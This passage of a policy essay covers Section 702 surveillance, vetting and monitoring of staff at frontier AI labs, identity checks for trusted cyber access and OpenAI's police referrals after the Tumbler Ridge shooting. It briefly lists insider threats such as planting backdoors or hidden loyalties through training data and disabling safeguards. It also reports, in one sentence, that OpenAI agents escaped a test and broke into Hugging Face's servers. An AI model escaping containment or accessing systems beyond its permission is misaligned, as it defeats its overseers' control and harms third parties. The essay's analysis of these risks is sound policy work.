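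The Board still publishes staff reports under rules for periods without a quorum. According to its *Events and Press* page, staff concluded in a spring 2026 report that Section 702 was among the country's most valuable tools and that the recent reforms were helping privacy. Williams, who had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term, also wrote an article urging Congress to renew the law. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Wyden's objection that the only member left was a former Trump appointee. The staff report may well be right, since the 2014 Board also found Section 702 valuable. But readers can no longer tell whether members from the other party would have agreed, which was the reason for having five members.

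### The case for Section 702

Defenders of Section 702 often cite Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when Zazi emailed the contact for help with explosives. The NSA told the FBI, which arrested him before he could attack. Critics reply that British investigators had already found the contact's email address, so the government could have got an individual order. That may be true of Zazi, but it does not address the other cases the Board found in 2014.

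The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing rely on Section 702, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2026 that losing it would increase the risk to American forces. Nobody outside government can check these claims in detail. They mostly concern the monitoring of foreigners, and provide much less evidence for the value of searching the collected data for Americans.

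Officials argue that a warrant would often be impossible to get for those searches. Of the FBI's 7,413 search terms in the 2025 count, at least 786 were meant mainly to protect the person searched for, such as the target of a foreign hacking attempt, and a judge could not find probable cause against a victim. Supporters of a warrant rule have proposed exceptions for consent and emergencies, which would cover many of these cases. Another 3,934 terms concerned people who were already the target or subject of an FBI investigation, and a warrant would matter most for them. In April 2024, a House amendment to require warrants failed on a tie of 212 to 212.

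The defenders' strongest evidence that oversight works is the fall in improper searches. The surveillance court demanded reports on the abuses, auditors measured them, and Congress made the reforms permanent. Nothing comparable happened during the 30 years of the Security Index. But the reforms took more than a decade from the passage of Section 702, and the FBI made hundreds of thousands of improper searches in the meantime.

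### A lapsed law that still operates

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Some Democrats who had supported it changed their minds after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence (DNI). The Republican Senate leader, John Thune, said, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel, 2026). Just before the deadline, Trump nominated a federal prosecutor, Jay Clayton, for the permanent post, but Congress had already failed to agree on an extension.

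The surveillance continues regardless, because the court approved a year of collection in March 2026 and the law lets existing orders run their full term. Agencies can keep collecting, and companies have to comply, until 17 March 2027. After that date, the government would generally need a court order for each target, unless Congress acts. In April, two senior senators asked the government to publish the court's March order within 15 days. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news digest from the anoni.net community, the order was still secret at the start of December. Most members of Congress and the public therefore have to debate renewal without the court's latest findings on how agencies have behaved.

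In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore Section 702. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) describes a Republican senator's plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before then, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". In Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 advocacy groups opposing the use of the defence bill to restore Section 702. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the bill.

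The expiry date has given Congress leverage that it lacked over the Security Index, because the power ends unless legislators renew it. Congress extended the power without substantive changes in 2012, but its supporters had to accept new limits in 2018 and 2024. In 2026, doubts about a single appointment were enough to stop a renewal. However, expiry ends the power to monitor foreign terrorists along with the power that people object to.

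### Using AI to search the data

AI could greatly reduce the work of searching intercepted messages. MINARET relied on staff to read the traffic and decide what to pass on, which limited how many people it could follow. An AI system can read every message and look for a pattern of behaviour without being given a name.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework that banned some uses, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum safeguards. The Trump administration replaced it on 5 June 2026. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum requires agencies to respect constitutional rights and privacy law but gives them little guidance on how. Although EPIC campaigns for stricter rules, agencies do now have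 fewer specific instructions than under the old framework.

The rules on Section 702 searches come from the law and the surveillance court, so the change of memorandum did not repeal them. A search must still be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and an FBI lawyer must approve any use of the tool that runs searches in batches. But these rules depend on a member of staff choosing a search term and being able to explain the choice. They fit less well when a model reads a whole collection and flags Americans as suspicious. It is unclear what the lawyer would approve or the auditors would count when nobody has entered a name.

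## Vetting and monitoring staff at frontier AI companies

An AI company already knows who works for it and what each person can access, information that the intelligence agencies lacked when they compiled their lists. A nuclear weapons unit has the same advantage. But an AI company's most dangerous asset is a file that someone can copy, and its employees can leave for a competitor whenever they like.

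### What an insider could do

An insider at a frontier AI company could cause serious harm in at least four ways:

- Steal the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. The files can run to terabytes, but copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). RAND, a research organisation, warned in its 2024 study of weight security that a thief would have an almost unlimited ability to abuse the model.
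- Disable safeguards, for example by switching off the filters that block requests about pathogens.
- Use an unreleased model. Khawam and Schnabel point out that internal models are typically more capable than the public versions and less constrained. This insider would not need to steal anything.
- Plant a hidden loyalty, by training a model to serve one person or group in secret. The *Threat Model* chapter of a security standard that the SL5 Task Force published in May 2026 covers a related danger, in which someone tampers with training data to give a model a hidden flaw or "backdoor".

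Insiders can also leak research ideas. RAND considers these harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's memories, and someone can learn them from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Limits on access hinder both a spy who steals weights for a government and an employee who uses an unreleased model to design a pathogen. But the two have very different motives, and background checks that look for foreign ties will mostly catch the spy.

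### How many people have dangerous access

No reliable public count exists of how many people hold each kind of access. The draft treaty on superintelligence estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that probably hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that most work at these companies does not require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights. So the number of people across the industry who need to be able to copy weights may be in the dozens or low hundreds. Thousands probably use unreleased models in their ordinary work. It is even harder to estimate how many people can switch off safeguards or alter training data.

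More people may have access to sensitive code than need it. Five people told Reuters that employees had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of projects they did not work on. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

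OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. The complaints come mostly from anonymous sources, but the company has acted as if its security needed improvement. One of those sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security in August 2026.

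A company can therefore reduce the number of dangerous insiders by redesigning its systems, but governments have no similar way to reduce the number of trained virologists.

### Matching the vetting to the access

Khawam and Schnabel propose three grades of vetting, mainly for foreign employees. The grade depends on how much harm a person's access could cause.

| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
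|---|---|
| Ordinary work | A check of immigration status and a search of government restriction lists |
| Using unreleased models, or testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties |
| Moving raw weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review modelled on the government's rules for security clearances, and continuous vetting |

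The middle grade is poorly suited to preventing catastrophic misuse. An employee who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen may learn a lot about making one, but a review of foreign contacts would reveal little about whether that employee wants to kill people. Bruce Ivins might well have passed such a review. The scheme also doesn't clearly cover people who choose training data, although they could plant a hidden loyalty in a model without access to its weights.

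*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter scheme for Security Level 5, RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. The standard sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. A company that does its own vetting would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also whenever someone moves to a more sensitive role or their behaviour raises an alert. By comparison, the US armed forces repeat the background investigation of nuclear weapons staff every five years, although commanders also watch those staff constantly.

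The task force is still working out two approaches for the most sensitive posts, one of which relies on government investigators. Its list of *Open Questions* includes whether private vetting can ever be enough for these posts, or whether companies will need government information or new legal powers.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked for lessons in seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They describe three ways in which the government could vet AI staff:

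- It could give researchers in sensitive roles full security clearances, and then keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases for their names. Only US citizens would qualify.
- It could carry out parts of a clearance investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence agencies, without granting a clearance. This might work for foreign staff, but investigators would need new legal authority.
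- It could search security databases for names that a company submits, and tell the company only whether each person passed.

Pass-or-fail searches have been used at chemical plants, which once had to screen staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. The programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to a plant. Mitch and colleagues warn that such searches can flag innocent people because of outdated records. They can also miss insiders who are careless or motivated by money, because the databases mainly cover terrorism, espionage and serious crime.

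Clearing every employee would be impractical. A standard government background check can take months or years, and nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, by one measure cited in AI Frontiers. It makes more sense for companies to restrict access first and then investigate the people who still have it. If only a few dozen employees can move the model weights, a company can examine each of them closely, and most foreign researchers would not need vetting.

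### The government's offer of help and California's limits on it

Companies cannot search classified files on foreign agents, so the most thorough vetting needs government help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but they need not, and companies can decline to take part.

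The deadline was 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish what they agree with companies, and it is unclear whether the agencies have vetted anyone under it. The government also sent a mixed message about foreign staff. A week after making the offer, it told Anthropic that releasing two of the company's models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, would require a licence.

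California law complicates vetting by private investigators. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a job candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined roles.

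Either change would weaken a safeguard against mistakes. More than a third of people who appealed select agent refusals won by correcting factual errors, but an engineer who learns only that the government advised against them wouldn't know what to correct. A hearing before an independent judge who can read the file, like those the Energy Department offers its nuclear staff, would restore some of that protection.

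### The recording device in OpenAI's conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The company dismissed him the same day. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security cameras had shown him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it.

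Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan had been in touch with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. AsiaOne reports that one royal was in regular contact with him and wanted him to join an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

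Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he remained in custody, with another hearing due on 17 November. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked flights out of the country for Alfozan's wife and baby. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the official is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) reports the defence's view that the arrest was a surprise and that Alfozan was proud to work at OpenAI.

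Even if the prosecutors are right, graded vetting might not have prevented this. Alfozan worked in OpenAI's product team, and Khawam and Schnabel's scheme would give someone in an ordinary product role only the lightest check. A review of foreign contacts might have revealed the contact with the Saudi royal, but only if it had begun before the review and Alfozan had disclosed it. The device was allegedly meant to record conversations, which requires access to a room but not to a model.

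The case supports Khawam and Schnabel's recommendation to keep records of what employees ask internal AI tools. Those records appear to have helped investigators reconstruct what happened. They would be less useful as an early warning, because an employee planning an executive's trip to Saudi Arabia might make the same searches.

### Hiring people to watch the staff

Companies were already recruiting investigators before the arrest. Anthropic had made 33 counterintelligence hires by mid-November 2026, more than double its total for 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that some of Anthropic's recruits from the intelligence agencies fill "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Comparable counts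 for OpenAI and the other companies are not public, so Anthropic's figures may not reflect the industry.

Anthropic warned investors that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities, and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they join. A background check before hiring can expose a false identity but not later pressure, which is the main argument for continuing to monitor employees.

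Investigators looking for leaks will also find employees who talk to outsiders for other reasons. The company then has to decide whether an employee was stealing information, being careless or criticizing the company.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. The news came out on 1 October, when *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

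OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the researchers had shared.

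The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They feared that the way the company talked about their departure had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

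Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule on confidential material, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of what they were saying. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the rule, the messages, and how the company treated other employees who broke the rule.

A similar dispute arose in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had reprimanded him for sharing his memo about weak security with the board after a serious security incident. The company then dismissed him over a planning document he had shown to outside researchers months earlier. By his account, managers told him the security memo was why they fired him instead of giving him a warning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned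 that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, but noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

Monitoring for spies could catch critics instead, though none of this proves that it did. OpenAI mentioned an investigation in 2026 but did not explain in its public statement how that investigation began. The risk exists because the evidence would look similar in both cases. A log might record that an employee sent an internal document to someone outside the company. Whether that is espionage or a safety report depends on who received it and why, and the company makes that judgment even when the document embarrasses it.

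Silencing critics would also make theft easier. Employees warned OpenAI about its shared code, and Aschenbrenner says his memo was also about security. Staff who expect punishment for raising a problem will learn to keep quiet. Companies could reduce this risk by writing down exactly what employees may tell named outside evaluators. They could also have someone independent of management review any dismissal that follows a safety complaint.

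### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, bars companies from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. It also invalidates the kind of contract or policy that would stop them from reporting. Protection depends on three conditions:

1. The employee's job must involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety researchers would probably qualify, but a product engineer who happened to notice something wrong might not.
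2. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

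Complaints about poor security can qualify because SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. An employee who reports that the company is ignoring its framework is therefore reporting a breach of the law.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard would help an employee whose employer had searched for an old rule violation to justify the dismissal.

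The law's biggest gap is that it protects only reports made to certain recipients, who do not include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR. Messages to METR would not by themselves have protected the three researchers under SB 53, though anything they reported to managers might have. Restricting the recipients protects trade secrets, and the attorney general can keep a document confidential more reliably than a newspaper can. But companies now ask outside evaluators to investigate serious incidents, and those evaluators depend on employees who can speak to them freely. Extending protection to reports made to evaluators the company itself has engaged would expose few additional secrets.

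### Whether anyone monitors the executives

Graded vetting depends on a person's direct access, so it can miss senior executives. A chief executive may never log in to the servers that hold the model weights, but can tell someone who does to copy a model or remove a safeguard. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its superintelligence lab, according to Constantin. This rule restricts executives from other parts of the company, but not the people who run the lab.

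A rule that two authorised people must approve sensitive tasks could also bind executives, if a company allowed no exceptions. The National Security Agency adopted such a rule after Edward Snowden's leaks. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be real threats. But at a company, the second person usually works for the executive whose order they would have to refuse. Security staff would face the same problem when investigating executives, who set their pay.

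SB 53 addresses a small part of this problem. It requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Developers do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

Outside inspectors could check whether a company's rules on copying model weights apply to its chief executive, though they might not be able to stop its leaders from using the models to seize power. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of improving security at AI companies. Only the one with legally binding standards includes in-person government inspections and protection for whistleblowers, and they expect it to cost the industry the most.

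## Identity checks and police referrals for users of AI models

An AI company can investigate its employees before giving them access to a model, but it knows very little about most of its customers. OpenAI gives security specialists access to extra capabilities if they prove who they are. It also scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence and reports some users to the police.

### One researcher's route through OpenAI's programme

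A request to take apart a piece of malware may come from somebody defending a hospital or somebody who wants to attack one. The two requests can look identical, so a cautious model refuses both. Under trusted access, the company also considers who is making the request.

OpenAI's programme was called Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. In June 2026 the company offered a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group of "trusted defenders", according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that the company added two access tiers, Blue and Red, in August. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as the company's first with "Critical" hacking ability. With the right tools,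 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A self-employed researcher who analyses malware, for example, must have a paid plan and a physical security key before she can start OpenAI's identity check. The key is a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy to another machine. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet both requirements. Persona, an outside verification firm, then checks her government ID. OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of her device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

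OpenAI also weighs what an applicant intends to do, the risks, and how much she could contribute to cybersecurity generally. She must be at least 18, and she may work only on systems she owns or has explicit permission to test. If OpenAI turns her down, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or tell her what the checks found.

If OpenAI approves her, she gets Blue access. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

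| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Secure coding, threat modelling | Ordinary safeguards |
| Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol |
| Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on Astra too, and access to specialised models |

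OpenAI continues to monitor users after approving them. Its systems can block or slow a request that looks like an attack, or send it to a different model. A researcher who turns off her account's security settings can lose access and must then repeat the identity check. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that requires separate approval, can connect only from internet addresses on an agreed list.

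OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak do not give the number of approved users. Staff could follow the work of a few hundred people individually, but with tens of thousands they would have to leave most of the monitoring to software.

### Anthropic's selected organisations, and access for biologists

Anthropic started with a narrower scheme, Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

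Anthropic chose the organisations itself, so it did not have to check the identities of thousands of strangers. But it had to guess who most needed the model, and a small charity running important software is easier to overlook than a large technology company. The selected organisations also had a head start of only two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

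OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 described a similar arrangement for biology, in which vetted customers in fields such as biodefence could use a less restricted version of the model. A biology programme could in principle build on the FBI's checks of people who work with dangerous pathogens, but there is no equivalent register of independent security researchers.

### What the exchange achieves and who gets around it

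Under trusted access, people give up anonymity and some privacy in return for a more useful model. A researcher can decline and keep using ordinary ChatGPT, much as an Energy Department employee can refuse reliability screening and look for other work. This choice makes the intrusion easier to justify than secret monitoring.

Knowing who a user is also helps reviewers interpret her activity. A reviewer who knows that a user analyses malware for a living is less likely to repeat the FBI's mistake with Steven Hatfill. If the user proves her identity with a passport, the company also learns her nationality, which Anthropic could not check when it shut off two models in June.

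An identity check cannot establish that someone's intentions are good. Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, would have passed one easily. Recording users' names may deter criminals who want to stay out of prison, but it would not deter somebody who expects to die in the attack.

The physical key makes it much harder to steal an account by tricking its owner into revealing a password, but it does not stop the researcher from lending the key to a friend. Large customers pose a related problem. OpenAI approves the organisation and the organisation's administrators decide which employees get access, so vetting for the most powerful tier is partly left to OpenAI's customers.

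Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without an account, and attackers already use these models. Trusted access can protect only capabilities that downloadable models still lack.

It also shuts out honest people. Daybreak is not available in every region, and freelancers cannot apply for Red, however good their records are. OpenAI has also removed some Blue users' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but it did not promise to restore their access, and it did not offer anything like the Energy Department's hearings.

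OpenAI has tried to widen access by other means. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Later in September, the company offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to help defend civilian infrastructure against Russian attacks. Both measures do more for defenders with institutional backing than for researchers working alone.

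### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, a Canadian user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account to staff. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. Management decided not to contact the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

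On 10 February 2026 the same user, an 18-year-old, carried out a mass shooting in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that, according to police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account despite the ban. Its system for catching banned users had missed the account, so the company had lost track of a user who had worried its staff.

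The school shooting case shows in unusual detail how a company decided whether to report a user, although the attack was far smaller than the catastrophes that most proposals for targeted monitoring are meant to prevent. Trusted access would never have covered the attacker, who had no special skill and did not need an advanced hacking model.

Trusted access selects people by what a model would enable them to do, while a police referral depends on what they have said or done. A company cannot list future school shooters the way it can list verified security researchers, so it has to scan the conversations of hundreds of millions of people to find them. This scanning is mass surveillance, even if humans read only the conversations that software flags.

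### The old threshold for telling the police and the new one

In June 2025, OpenAI's policy was to refer a user to the police only if it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, defended the decision not to refer the user who later carried out the attack. She wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that staff had not identified credible and imminent planning. The attack came eight months later, so staff may well have applied the rule correctly, but a rule that requires imminence tends to miss people who are still months from acting.

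The new rule still requires an imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI will now accept less evidence of one. A user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today, which would mean it now interprets "imminent" quite loosely.

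The letter also dates the work with these experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have relaxed its criteria before the shooting without applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Rechecking old bans would have been much easier than finding new suspects, because staff had already read the banned users' conversations.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the current procedure.

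1. Software scans what users write and how they behave for possible violations.
2. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, including any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on.
3. In the more serious cases, investigators assess the overall risk using structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

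The post did not mention Tumbler Ridge, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Officers might have found weapons or a plan, or only a teenager with violent fantasies whom they could not charge with a crime.

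### What Canada has done since

O'Leary made three voluntary commitments to the Canadian government: direct points of contact for its police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would go further by requiring chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in late September, when Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. His statement followed media reports suggesting that ChatGPT had coached the attacker (The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026)). British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for a Criminal Code change to hold AI companies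 accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California in September. Their case centres on a duty to warn the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. The closest precedent is probably the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, in which California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI's staff had less to go on than a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask questions. They had only an account and its messages, but some of them were alarmed enough by those messages to want to call the police.

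A ruling for the province would probably lead companies to report many more people, because they could owe large damages for failing to report an attacker but might face little penalty for reporting a harmless user.

The public still has not seen the messages that OpenAI's staff debated, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was. The attorney general said the company refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026)). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026)).

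### How many referrals prove well founded

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Nobody outside the company can calculate what share of the referrals were well founded.

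OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or any error rates.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. Police believed he was planning to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested the man on 19 June 2026, three days after they received the information and a day before they thought he might act.

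Police arrested a Brazilian man after he told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his son, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC story. They found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances at his home. The head of the state's cybercrime unit said that everything OpenAI had reported was true. The man denied intending to harm his son, and his lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot. He was released after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and a ban on contacting the boy. By September prosecutors had not charged him, and the investigation was continuing.

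The police may have saved a child's life, or they may have locked up a man for nearly eight weeks over things he typed but would never have done. The noose supports their fear of a suicide but is weaker evidence of a plan to kill someone else. It is hard to say whether the referral was well founded, even though OpenAI chose this case as an example. The arrest took place in June, so the referral cannot be one of the 200 made in the third quarter.

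The farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI had given investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts also stress the need to examine whole conversations. A disturbing message means something different if the user was answering a leading question or writing a story. Companies could easily fix this by sending both sides of the conversation.

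### The dispute over privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague or relative, including violent thoughts they do not intend to act on. If they expect a company to report them, some will stop sharing these thoughts, including a few who might have taken a chatbot's advice to seek help. Nuclear weapons staff had a similar reason to avoid doctors. A private company can also refer someone to the police without asking a judge, whereas the FBI needs a court order to wiretap a suspect in the United States.

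Governments also request stored conversations. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 620 requests for other information about users. The figures for the previous six months were 75 and 224. These requests are separate from the referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative, and many may concern serious crimes. But when a company stores conversations to check them for danger, they are also available to investigators with other purposes.

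OpenAI replies that only trained reviewers assess flagged conversations, on secure systems and with limited access to users' information. These limits are a reasonable answer to the fear that curious employees will browse private chats, but they do not answer the objection to scanning everyone. OpenAI reserves police referrals for the most serious cases and says it consults civil liberties experts, psychologists and law enforcement specialists. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI's account of its procedure does not mention any way to contest a referral. A mistaken ban can be reversed, but someone arrested after a mistaken referral may already have lost a job or contact with their children.

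Some privacy advocates reject the idea that people must choose between privacy and safety. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*, which concerns age checks for teenagers, acknowledges some tension between the two but warns that governments and companies have previously used child safety as an excuse to weaken privacy. At Tumbler Ridge, though, OpenAI had already read the messages, so withholding them protected the user's privacy only from the police, who might have intervened.

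OpenAI is adding milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone appears fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). An innocent user loses much less from a paused account than from a police visit. But a determined attacker can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or switch to another chatbot.

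## Tracking AI researchers under an international agreement

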